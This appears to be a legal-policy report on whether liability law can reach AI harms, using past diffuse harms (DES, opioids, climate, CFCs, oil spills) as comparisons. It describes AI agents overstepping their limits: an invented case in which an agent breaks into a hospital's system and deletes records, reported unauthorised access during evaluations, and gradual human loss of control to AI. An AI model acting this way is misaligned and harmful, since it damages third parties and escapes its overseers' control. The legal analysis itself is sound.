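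Hosting most of the AI in use would not be enough to let developers limit total use. Suppose hosted models supply 70 of the 100 units of AI in the earlier example, and downloaded models supply the other 30. If all the hosting developers cut their supply by 60%, total use would fall to 58 units, just below the threshold of 60 at which people begin to lose control. But if customers replaced four-fifths of the lost supply with open models, total use would fall only to 91.6 units. A ban on new open releases would prevent better open models, but it would not remove the copies already in circulation.

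Copies of the largest open-weight models still need a lot of computing power to run, and many companies rent that power from cloud providers. A government could therefore limit the use of these models by requiring cloud providers to refuse certain customers or uses, even if the developer was abroad or had shut down. This would work less well for smaller models, which people can run on their own machines.

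## What happened when earlier diffuse harms had known producers

In earlier cases of widespread harm, governments and victims could name the companies that made a dangerous pregnancy drug, supplied the pills behind the American opioid epidemic, extracted most of the world's coal and oil, and manufactured the gases that thinned the ozone layer. Knowing the producers helped protect the ozone layer, but it has not stopped climate change, and in the two drug cases it mostly led to payments long after the damage.

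### DES: a known drug from an unknown company

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. Years later, some daughters born from those pregnancies developed a rare vaginal cancer. The first scientific report linking the cancer to DES appeared in 1971, and the US Food and Drug Administration told companies that year to stop promoting the drug to pregnant women.

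The cancer was so unusual in young women that doctors could trace it to DES, but the women could seldom find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. About 200 companies made the drug to the same formula, and pharmacists handed out whichever brand they had in stock. Someone who sues over a dangerous product normally has to prove that the defendant made it, so most of the early lawsuits failed.

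The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) offered a way around this. Judith Sindell, who had developed a tumour, relied partly on an older case in which two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and one of them hit a man in the eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court held each hunter liable for the whole loss unless he could prove the shot was not his. The judges in *Sindell* would not apply this rule directly to DES, because both hunters had been in court, whereas Sindell's appeal involved only five of some 200 companies, and the one that had harmed her might not be among them.

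The judges voted four to three to create market-share liability instead. A victim must sue companies that together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company then pays the fraction of her damages that matches its market share, unless it proves that it did not make the pills her mother took. One company had already avoided liability by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

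Suppose a woman's damages come to $1 million, and she sues three companies that had 40%, 30% and 20% of the market. They pay $400,000, $300,000 and $200,000, so she receives $900,000. The companies with the other 10% may have closed or be beyond the court's reach, and the Supreme Court of California ruled in 1988 that the three defendants do not have to cover the missing share. Under joint and several liability, which applied to the two hunters, she could have collected the full $1 million from any one defendant, which would then have had to recover the others' shares itself.

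The rule looks fairer over many cases than in a single one, where a company with a fifth of the market probably did not make the pills in question. Suppose 1,000 women each have damages of $100,000. If everyone knew who had made which pills, the company would pay in full in about 200 cases, or $20 million. Under market-share liability, it pays $20,000 in each of the 1,000 cases, also $20 million in total. The judges took this argument from an article by Naomi Sheiner, who was a law student at the time, according to Page's *Write This Down* (2019).

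### Why most states did not adopt the rule

Only about half a dozen states adopted any version of market-share liability, and the details differed. New York went especially far, with its highest court ruling in 1989 that a company owed its share even if it could prove the victim had not taken its pills, because it had exposed the public to the risk.

Other courts objected to making a company pay for an injury it had probably not caused. Page describes further worries, including that the rule would discourage drug research and that such a large change should be left to legislatures. The market shares were also very hard to calculate. One Los Angeles judge spent more than four weeks on them and concluded that the data did not exist. In the case that led Illinois to reject the rule in 1990, the defendants presented evidence that 63 of the 81 possible manufacturers had never been before the court.

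Courts have also mostly confined the rule to identical products. According to *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004), most courts have treated it as a solution to a problem unique to DES. *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*, a survey by Reed Smith, a law firm that opposes the rule, lists courts' refusals to apply it to asbestos, cigarettes and, in June 2026, ultra-processed food. Georgia has banned the rule by statute.

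The survey's main exception is a New Hampshire case about MTBE, a petrol additive that had contaminated groundwater. Petrol from different suppliers had mixed in the same tanks and pipelines, so nobody could separate one company's MTBE from another's. A jury put the state's total damages at about $816 million and ExxonMobil's market share at about 29%. The state's supreme court upheld the resulting $236 million award in 2015.

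Market-share liability would not fit AI easily. Models differ in price, ability and safeguards, and a developer that gives away its weights could have a tiny share of the market by revenue and a large one by use. The rule was also designed for a different problem, in which one company's product injured the victim but nobody knows which company made it. In a gradual loss of control, an employer would know whose model had replaced its clerks, but the harm would come from many developers and their customers together. A court could use market shares to divide damages among developers, but it would first need another reason to hold them liable.

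### Opioids: large payments despite a disputed legal theory

Investigators could find out which companies had supplied which opioids. American companies must report shipments of these drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration, and records made public in 2019 covered about 76 billion pain pills delivered between 2006 and 2012.

It was hard to link a company to a particular death, because doctors had prescribed the opioid pills, pharmacists had dispensed them, and many of the people who died had moved on to heroin or illegal fentanyl. States, counties and cities therefore relied heavily on public nuisance, one of the claims that California is now making against OpenAI. They argued that manufacturers such as Purdue Pharma and Johnson & Johnson had played down the risk of addiction, and that distributors had ignored suspicious orders.

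Oklahoma won an early trial against Johnson & Johnson in 2019, when a judge ordered the company to pay $465 million towards dealing with the opioid epidemic, although it had sold only about 3% of the prescription opioids in the state. The Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned the judgment in November 2021, holding that the state's public nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. Two of its reasons were that a manufacturer generally has no control over a product after selling it, and that the manufacturer might otherwise remain liable for the product forever. Ohio's supreme court also blocked such claims in 2024, because it found that a state product liability statute had replaced them.

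Oklahoma's point about control would help the developer of an open-weight model. It would be a much weaker defence for the developer of a hosted model, and weaker still for OpenAI in the Hugging Face case.

Most of the large opioid companies paid anyway. They faced thousands of lawsuits, and losing even a few could have been extremely expensive. In 2022 Johnson & Johnson and the three largest distributors finalised settlements worth up to $26 billion, and the total companies have agreed to pay has since passed $50 billion. Governments could ask for such large sums because they had treatment costs, police budgets and death certificates as evidence of the harm. A government that blamed AI for its citizens' loss of influence could perhaps measure the lost income tax, but it would have no comparable evidence for most of the harm.

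The settlements also required the distributors to set up an independent clearing house that combines their data, because a pharmacy could otherwise split a suspicious order between them without any one distributor noticing. This provides some of the combined tracking of separate users that most shared aquifers still lack.

But all this came late. American opioid deaths rose from about 50,000 in 2019 to about 82,000 in 2022, mainly because of illegally made fentanyl, which drug companies could not have withdrawn from the market.

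### Fossil carbon: known shares, but no payment

Climate change is probably the closest of these cases to a gradual loss of control, since nearly everyone contributes to it by doing something useful. Its producers are also well documented. In 2014 the researcher Richard Heede published an analysis that led to the Carbon Majors database, which the think tank InfluenceMap now runs. He used the production records of coal, oil, gas and cement producers to estimate the carbon dioxide and methane that resulted. Ninety producers, some of them state-owned, accounted for 63% of industrial emissions between 1751 and 2010.

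Most of these emissions came from customers, such as power stations and drivers, burning the fuel. The data show who supplied the carbon, but not how much of the blame belongs to those customers. AI developers and deployers could have the same disagreement over how to divide the blame.

In 2015, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued RWE, a German energy company that burns coal in its own power stations, for part of the cost of protecting his house in Huaraz. The house is below a glacial lake that he feared would flood as the ice melted. According to Clean Energy Wire, his lawyers estimated RWE's share in causing global warming at roughly 0.38%. At that share, RWE would owe €15,200 if protection cost €4 million.

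A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the judges applied the but-for test and found that the flood risk would remain even without RWE's emissions. They also reasoned that emissions from all companies mix in the atmosphere, so nobody can attribute one person's harm to a particular emitter.

The higher court in Hamm disagreed and heard evidence, which included a site visit to Peru. In May 2025 it dismissed the case because it found only about a 1% chance that water from the lake would reach the house within 30 years, and that water would be a few centimetres deep and too slow to threaten the structure.

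The court agreed with Lliuya on the principle. EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025) reproduces the court's explanation that a polluter may have to take preventive measures if its emissions threaten someone's property. If the polluter refuses, a court could make it pay the costs in proportion to its share of emissions.

RWE had argued that this reasoning would allow people to sue every citizen. The presiding judge replied that one person's contribution is too small to create liability. Almost everyone also counts as a cause under the NESS test, but a court could accept that and, for the reason the judge gave, hold only the significant contributors liable.

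According to CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*, a claim like Lliuya's against RWE does not depend on fault. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) adds that liability could arise even if the emissions were lawful. This would matter for gradual loss of control, because developers might contribute to it without breaking any rule. But Morgan Lewis also notes that the court's remarks on liability are not binding. RWE (2025) objected that making German companies liable for global climate change would have unforeseeable consequences for the country's industry.

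The ruling would be difficult to apply to AI even if other courts followed it. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount whoever emits it, so a company's share of emissions is a reasonable measure of its contribution. AI has no equivalent unit, because a million requests to a model might be for birthday greetings or for decisions about who gets a mortgage. The German claim also protects property, and people can lose political influence without any damage to their property.

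### What governments owe when private companies emit

On 23 July 2025, two months after the Hamm ruling, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, issued an opinion on what governments must do about climate change. The opinion is not binding, but Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes it as authoritative guidance on existing law.

The court found that governments must take care to regulate private companies' emissions, but it did not treat those emissions as the governments' own acts. A government can be responsible if it fails to pass suitable laws or limit what companies emit. Granting licences to explore for fossil fuels, or subsidising fossil fuels, may be part of such a failure. But a government that has taken every measure in its power is not responsible simply because the harm continues.

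Some governments had argued that too many countries contribute to climate change for any one of them to be held responsible. The court disagreed, partly because scientists can work out each country's total contribution to emissions. An injured country can bring a claim against one country that broke its obligations without including all the others.

The court also held that a country can be responsible for breaching a duty even if nobody proves that the breach caused harm. To get reparations, however, an injured country must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its loss. The court accepted that this link is weaker for climate change than for local pollution, but it did not accept that the link is impossible to prove.

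A similar duty for AI would make governments answerable before anyone had worked out how much influence people had lost. But the climate duties come from environmental treaties and long-standing rules against harming other countries' environments, and no international court has recognised an equivalent duty to prevent gradual loss of control. Even for climate change, each government answers only for its own conduct, and none is in charge of the total. According to a comment from the University of Auckland, the opinion contains relatively little about private actors, but this focus on governments could be a strength.

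### CFCs: controlling a harm at the factory

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Millions of people released CFCs, but fairly few chemical companies made them, and DuPont had about a quarter of the world market.

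DuPont and other CFC producers resisted regulation for years, but by 1986 DuPont supported international limits and had reason to expect it could sell the replacements. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Developing countries got more time and, from the early 1990s, money from a shared fund.

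The Montreal Protocol counted a country's consumption of CFCs as production plus imports minus exports, which officials could check at factories and borders without tracking individual users. A country that made 100,000 tonnes, imported 10,000 and exported 40,000 had consumed 70,000 tonnes. No one had to prove that a particular company's gas had caused a particular person's skin cancer. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a producer could not easily escape the limits by moving to one of them.

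Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, which makes cheating harder to hide. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply after the discovery. In a 2022 UN-backed assessment, scientists projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level over most of the world by around 2040, and over Antarctica by around 2066.

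Existing substitutes only partly explain why the treaty worked. Companies had alternatives for some uses, but developed others only once they could see that limits were coming. Some replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

AI differs from CFCs in two ways. First, factories had to make more CFCs for every new can, whereas people can copy an open-weight model without its developer producing anything. Second, people who bought refrigerators did not care which gas kept their food cold, but a firm that automates its office often wants to employ fewer people, so the obvious substitute for AI is the human labour it is trying to avoid paying for. AI that assists employees would be a better substitute, but only where it was nearly as cheap as replacing them.

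### Oil spills and nuclear accidents: naming the payer in advance

The treaties on oil pollution grew out of the wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* off Cornwall in 1967. Under the current versions, a tanker's registered owner must pay for pollution damage even if it took reasonable care (strict liability), with a few exceptions such as damage from acts of war. Victims generally cannot sue the crew or the company that hired the ship under these rules, so they do not have to work out who was at fault. An owner whose ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance or other financial security.

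In return, the treaties cap what the owner pays, unless it caused the damage deliberately or recklessly. The caps are in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth roughly $1.40. For a tanker of 50,000 gross tons, the cap is about 33 million SDR. If a spill causes 150 million SDR of damage, the owner's insurer pays the first 33 million, and an international fund pays the remaining 117 million. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the fund. The fund stops paying once total compensation reaches 203 million SDR, or about $280 million, although some countries belong to a further fund that raises this limit to 750 million SDR.

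These limits can be far too low. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the treaties provided about €172 million, but Spanish courts later put the damage at more than €1.5 billion.

Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s. Safety rules, such as the requirement for double hulls, probably explain more of this drop than liability does.

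Nuclear treaties similarly make a plant's operator liable regardless of fault. Under the revised Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe and took effect in 2022, an operator's liability must be at least €700 million per accident. A linked convention uses public money to raise the total to €1.5 billion. In the United States, each nuclear site carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and contributions provide more than $16 billion.

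Even a producer with unlimited liability might be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Japan set no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but it required only ¥120 billion of financial cover for a site like Fukushima Daiichi. Compensation for the 2011 disaster there has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times that amount, and the operator, TEPCO, could pay it only with government support.

Both systems usually hold the operator liable rather than the manufacturer, such as the shipowner rather than the shipyard. General Electric had supplied reactors at Fukushima, but Japanese law made TEPCO, the plant's operator, liable. By analogy, the company whose servers run a hosted model, which is often its developer, might be liable for the harm it causes. For a downloaded model, the deployer might be liable.

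These systems deal with accidents that happen at a known place and time. A law could make a developer pay for gradual loss of control, but nobody would know when payment was due.

### Which of the conditions AI meets

Knowing who produced a diffuse harm made the most difference when several other conditions also held. Sudden AI accidents come closer to meeting those conditions than gradual loss of control does.

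| Condition | Where it helped | Sudden AI accident | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | CFCs | Partly: few companies train the most capable models | Weakly: many companies supply models good enough for office work |
| Traceable signature | Opioid shipments, CFC-11 | Often for hosted models, less often for altered open ones | Mostly no: a parliament's loss of influence cannot be traced to one model |
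| Measurable damage | Opioids, oil spills | Usually | Partly: people can count jobs and tax revenue, but not influence |
| Substitutes | CFCs | Partly: safer models and better-contained tests | Weakly: human labour often costs more |
| Named payer | Oil spills, nuclear accidents | Not by a comparable treaty | No |

DES had around 200 producers and climate change has far more contributors, yet courts in California and Hamm found ways to divide responsibility. Lliuya lost because he could not show enough danger to his house. For gradual loss of control, the lack of an agreed measure of damage may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the number of developers.

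Governments could collect data before any harm is clear. The 1992 UN climate convention requires them to report their emissions, which is one reason the International Court of Justice could say that each country's contribution can be calculated. For AI, governments could start recording how much of national income goes to workers, or how many benefit claims and loan applications a person still decides. These figures would not show which developer was responsible for a change, but without them it would be hard to establish how much had changed.

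## What existing liability law can reach

Figures like these matter in court only if someone can bring a legal claim. The three main claims against an AI company today are negligence, product liability and public nuisance. They could make developers pay for much of the damage that an AI agent does to other people's computer systems, but they offer almost nothing to people who have lost influence without suffering an injury.

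Two invented cases show the difference:

- In the hospital case, a haulage company uses a hosted AI agent to arrange deliveries. The agent finds no free delivery slot at a hospital, so it breaks into the hospital's booking system and deletes records to make room. Restoring the system costs the hospital $2 million, and a cancelled operation leaves a patient with a lasting injury.
- In the region case, firms and public agencies hand most decisions about hiring, lending, planning permission and benefits to AI models from several developers over ten years. Services get faster and cheaper. Residents still vote and complain, but this rarely changes anything, because hardly any official can overrule the models. Nobody has suffered an injury or lost money.

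### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a kind of harm that the law recognises | The person or company that suffered the harm |
| Product liability | A product had a defect, and the defect caused an injury or damaged other property | In the US, anyone with such an injury or damage, including bystanders; under the new EU rules, people but not companies |
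| Public nuisance | The defendant unreasonably interfered with a right that the whole public shares, such as the use of a road or river | Public authorities; private claimants usually need a different kind of harm from everyone else's |

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose better containment for an AI agent costs $100,000 and would remove a 2% chance of $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $200,000, so a developer that skips the containment is negligent under this test.

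A product can be defective in three ways. A manufacturing defect makes one item differ from its intended design, a design defect makes every item more dangerous than it should be, and a missing warning leaves people unaware of a danger. American courts often test a design by asking whether a safer one was practical. A company can be liable for a manufacturing defect even if it was careful. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect, which could spare claimants from describing a safer design for a model whose internals they have never seen.

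### The hospital case in American courts

The hospital could sue the developer for negligence. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer could hardly claim that an agent breaking into a stranger's computers was unforeseeable. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Causation should be fairly simple to prove, because the agent's records should show what it did.

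In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts which see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Claimants would then have to prove that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while the industry is still working out what reasonable safety practices are. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

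American courts also generally don't let people recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The rule on financial losses doesn't bar the patient's claim, because the patient has a bodily injury.

The developer would probably blame the haulage company for giving the agent too much freedom. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, Eastland (2026) found few precedents for deciding who is responsible when both the developer and the user have shaped an agent's behaviour. A court could hold both liable, since more than one defendant can be negligent.

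Public nuisance fits the hospital case poorly, because breaking into one organisation's computers does not normally interfere with a right that everyone shares. A state would have a better argument if agents had disrupted emergency care across a city. California is using public nuisance against OpenAI, but no court has decided whether the doctrine applies.

### Whether AI is a product

To bring a product liability claim, the patient must first persuade an American court that the agent is a product. The traditional view is that software is a service, not a product.

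The main ruling the other way came in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies over her son's death. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that the company called its chatbot a service, but the federal court in Florida treated it as a product because the complaint blamed defects in its design. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court limited this to harm from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls the decision a "complete game-changer", which is too strong, since the court was only deciding whether the case could go ahead. The company has since settled (Stan 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), and a settlement sets no precedent.

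Other courts disagree about whether similar software is a product. In K.G.M., a California case about social media, the court ruled that the platforms were not products, so the product liability claims never reached the jury. The plaintiffs won on negligence instead. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that other California courts have ruled differently on this question.

More decisions should follow. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes three more suits, over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product. All these cases involve deaths, injuries or psychological harm, so even if the plaintiffs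 won every one, that would not establish that someone can sue over lost influence.

### Agents without intent, and the White House's preference for lawsuits

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is a poor fit for the hospital case because it requires proof of intent, and neither the developer nor the haulage company intended a break-in. In Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

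Careless developers can still be liable despite Weil's warning, because negligence requires no intent to cause harm. But negligence law doesn't cover cases where a developer and its customer both took reasonable care and the agent caused damage anyway. If the agent doesn't legally count as a product either, the hospital may have to bear the loss itself.

The Trump administration nevertheless prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). Eastland reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, also considers existing liability laws more effective than new rules. Trump has said that the Justice Department should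 step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the penalty for failing to do so.

An earlier federal framework was more protective of developers. The Fulcrum describes it as recommending that developers not be held responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and that Congress avoid open-ended liability. The framework is consistent with Bessent's position if developers are liable only for what their models do unprompted. It would be much harder to apply in the hospital case, where the customer gave the agent a harmless job and perhaps too many permissions.

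Relying on lawsuits also works only if someone can sue. The hospital case has at least two such claimants, but the region case may have none.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or a company's servers. AI developers count as manufacturers. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older models stay under the 1985 rules, but a model that its developer later modifies substantially would probably count as a new product.

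Some countries will not be ready by the deadline. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law, while five countries, including Spain, had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a party press release. If a country misses the deadline, people there generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so they would have to rely on its existing law for the time being.

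Under the directive, the injured patient must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can reasonably expect or that the law requires. Courts must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the company fails to hand over relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose
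- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

An agent that breaks into a hospital while arranging deliveries looks like an obvious malfunction. If the technology's complexity still made the case excessively difficult for a harmed patient to prove, a court would presume a defect, or its link to the damage, once the patient showed that it was likely. The patient would not have to explain how the model worked. The developer could try to rebut any of these presumptions.

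A developer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour is liable if that behaviour causes harm, and usually remains liable even if the defect arose from a later software update under its control. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, though countries may remove this defence for some products. If another manufacturer is also liable, liability is joint and several, and no contract can cap what the injured person receives.

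The hospital, however, cannot claim compensation under the directive, because only individuals can. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them. Hugging Face could not have claimed either. Both organisations would have to rely on a contract or national negligence law.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Material Tech's *Who's liable for AI harms* describes the proposal as allowing consumers to sue over faults by developers, providers or users. Many can already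 do so under national law, but without the help with proof that the directive would have given them. The proposal would not have helped the residents in the region case, because it left each country to define which kinds of damage count.

Free and open-source software is exempt if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a model online would normally be exempt, but a company that charges for one, or supplies it in exchange for personal data that it uses for purposes such as advertising, would not. A company that releases free weights to attract customers to its paid services might not be exempt either, because free supply can still be commercial. Courts will also have to decide whether a model with downloadable weights but secret training data counts as open-source. A business that builds an exempt model into its own product can be liable for the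 model's defects.

### Why the residents in the region case would probably lose

The first difficulty for the residents in the region case is that they have no injury the law recognises. Even people with financial losses can fail at this stage. A gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of households to move out in 2015 and 2016, and local businesses lost customers. The Supreme Court of California ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover purely financial losses through negligence. The residents have not even lost money. The EU directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but financial loss or discrimination alone does not trigger liability under it.

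American federal courts also require a concrete harm before they will hear a case. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled on the claims of 8,185 people whose files at a credit bureau wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. Only the 1,853 whose files the bureau had sent to other businesses could claim damages. A false label in a company's records was not enough, and reduced influence over a planning department is even less tangible. A resident wrongly refused a benefit by a model could challenge that decision, but winning would correct only that mistake, and the model would still be used to decide other cases.

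There is also no obvious defect. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) gives the example of a drone that lands by itself to avoid hitting a passenger aircraft. If the landing causes damage, product liability is hard to apply because the drone did what it was supposed to do. A model that assesses planning applications accurately has also done its job. The residents could propose a safer design, such as a model that left one application in five to human staff, but an agency could arrange that without changing the model.

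Negligence has a similar problem, because under Hand's comparison a court would need to put a value on the lost influence before it could decide which precautions were worth their cost.

A defendant could argue that the firms and agencies that chose the models knowingly accepted the risk of becoming dependent on them. This argument is much weaker against a resident who had no say in how the planning department worked. But residents also benefited from shorter waits and lower prices, and courts consider a product's usefulness when they judge its design and may subtract some benefits from damages. Custers and colleagues observe that one moral basis for liability is that those who benefit from an activity should bear some responsibility for it. In the region case, that would include almost everyone.

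Even if the residents got past all this, they would have trouble proving causation, because they may be unable to show that the harm would not have happened but for any single developer. The EU's presumptions don't solve this problem. They help people connect a defect in a complicated product with an injury when they cannot see how the product works, but here many products worked properly and many people decided to use them. Developers could also argue that managers and elected officials made the decisive choices, so the link to any one model is too remote.

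Time limits make it especially hard to sue over a ten-year process. Under the EU directive, a claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims also expire ten years after the product reached the market. If a developer released a model in January 2027, claims over that version would expire in January 2037, perhaps just as residents noticed what had happened. The ten-year limit rises to 25 years only for personal injuries that are slow to appear. Each new or substantially modified model starts a new ten-year period, so the residents could sue over recent models but not the ones that began the change. Many American states allow only two or three years from the injury or its discovery, and it would be hard to say when residents had discovered a slow loss of influence.

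Finally, some developers may have gone bankrupt or closed. The EU directive lets countries compensate people who cannot recover damages from a liable company, preferably without using public revenue, but doesn't require it. Even a rich developer might pay too late. If the region no longer has staff who know how to run a benefits office, money can help train new ones, but it cannot immediately replace ten years of lost experience.

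### If a state sues instead

State attorneys general already sue AI companies. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the case to give other plaintiffs a strategy to follow. In the region case, a state that sued would avoid some of the residents' problems, at least in the US.

| Obstacle | Does it fall away for an American state? |
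|---|---|
| No recognised injury | Partly: the state can sue on behalf of its population, but it still needs a law that the developer broke |
| No defect | Yes for nuisance and consumer protection claims, which require other proof of wrongdoing |
| Benefits accepted by users | No |
| Causation | Mostly not for damages; less of a problem for an order to stop unlawful conduct |
| Time limits | Often for public nuisance; less often for other claims |
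| Defendants unable to pay, or paying too late | No for damages, though a state may be able to get a court order earlier |

The US Supreme Court confirmed in 1982 that a state can sue to protect the physical and economic health and well-being of its residents in general. Puerto Rico had sued Virginia apple growers for allegedly discriminating against its workers, and the Court allowed the case even though only a small part of the population had applied for the jobs. The ruling covers only who may sue, so a state would still have to show that a developer broke the law. To claim public nuisance, it would need to persuade a court that political or economic influence is a public right, like the use of a river. If a developer had misled agencies about how easily people could take decisions back, the state might have a claim under consumer protection law.

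A state might also sue over its own losses, such as income tax from jobs replaced by AI. Courts may not accept this either. In 1972 the US Supreme Court refused to let Hawaii claim damages under federal competition law for harm to its general economy.

Time limits are the obstacle a state can avoid most easily. Under an old rule, they do not run against the government, and some American states still apply versions of that rule. In California, the passage of time also cannot legalize a public nuisance that actually obstructs a public right.

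Having benefited from the AI may be more awkward for a state that sues than for a resident, because in the region case the state's own agencies bought it. The developer could reply that officials chose which decisions to hand over, ignored chances to take them back and saved public money throughout. A government that relies on the developer's models to pay public benefits would also have a practical reason not to sue.

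Europe's new directive gives governments no equivalent role, since only individuals can bring claims. A public insurer that has paid for an injured patient's treatment could take over the patient's claim, but the region case involves no such injury.

### How far the common law can adapt

The common law, which judges develop case by case, has dealt with new technologies before, which is a good reason to doubt that AI needs a completely new system. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, and pointed to state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

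AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* adds that courts can apply the same rules on fraud, discrimination and negligence whether a person or a machine made the mistake. Defendants cannot excuse themselves by blaming the AI, and companies don't face extra lawsuits just for using it. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several lawsuits against AI providers, makes a similar case in Axios for using consumer protection and product liability law while Congress is deadlocked.

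One of the best precedents is a 1916 case in which New York's highest court allowed Donald MacPherson to sue Buick for negligence after a defective wheel on his car collapsed. At the time, American buyers who got their cars from a dealer had little chance of suing the manufacturer, because they had no contract with it. The court allowed the suit because Buick could foresee that carelessness would endanger whoever drove the car. A modern court could apply the same reasoning to the hospital, which has no contract with the agent's developer.

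Herbosch argues that courts can cope with uncertain causation, and uses medical malpractice as an example. Doctors often cannot say whether better treatment would have saved a patient. In a 1983 case from Washington State, a late cancer diagnosis had reduced a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died either way, but the court let his family's claim go ahead. Many states now award damages for the lost chance itself. If full damages were $1 million, a family would receive $140,000 for a loss of 14 percentage points.

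Both precedents support the hospital and the patient better than the residents. Judges changed who could sue Buick and how a family could prove its case, but MacPherson had been hurt and the cancer patient had died. Herbosch argues for targeted refinements to the law on harm from AI agents, and that argument does not require courts to treat a general loss of influence as an injury.

State courts can also reach opposite results on similar claims. Rhode Island's highest court rejected a public nuisance claim against lead paint manufacturers in 2008, partly because they no longer controlled the paint after selling it. Oklahoma's court later cited the same lack of control in the opioid case. But a California appeals court upheld much of a similar lead paint claim in 2017, and three companies later settled for $305 million. A developer of open-weight models could therefore face very different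 liability risks in different states.

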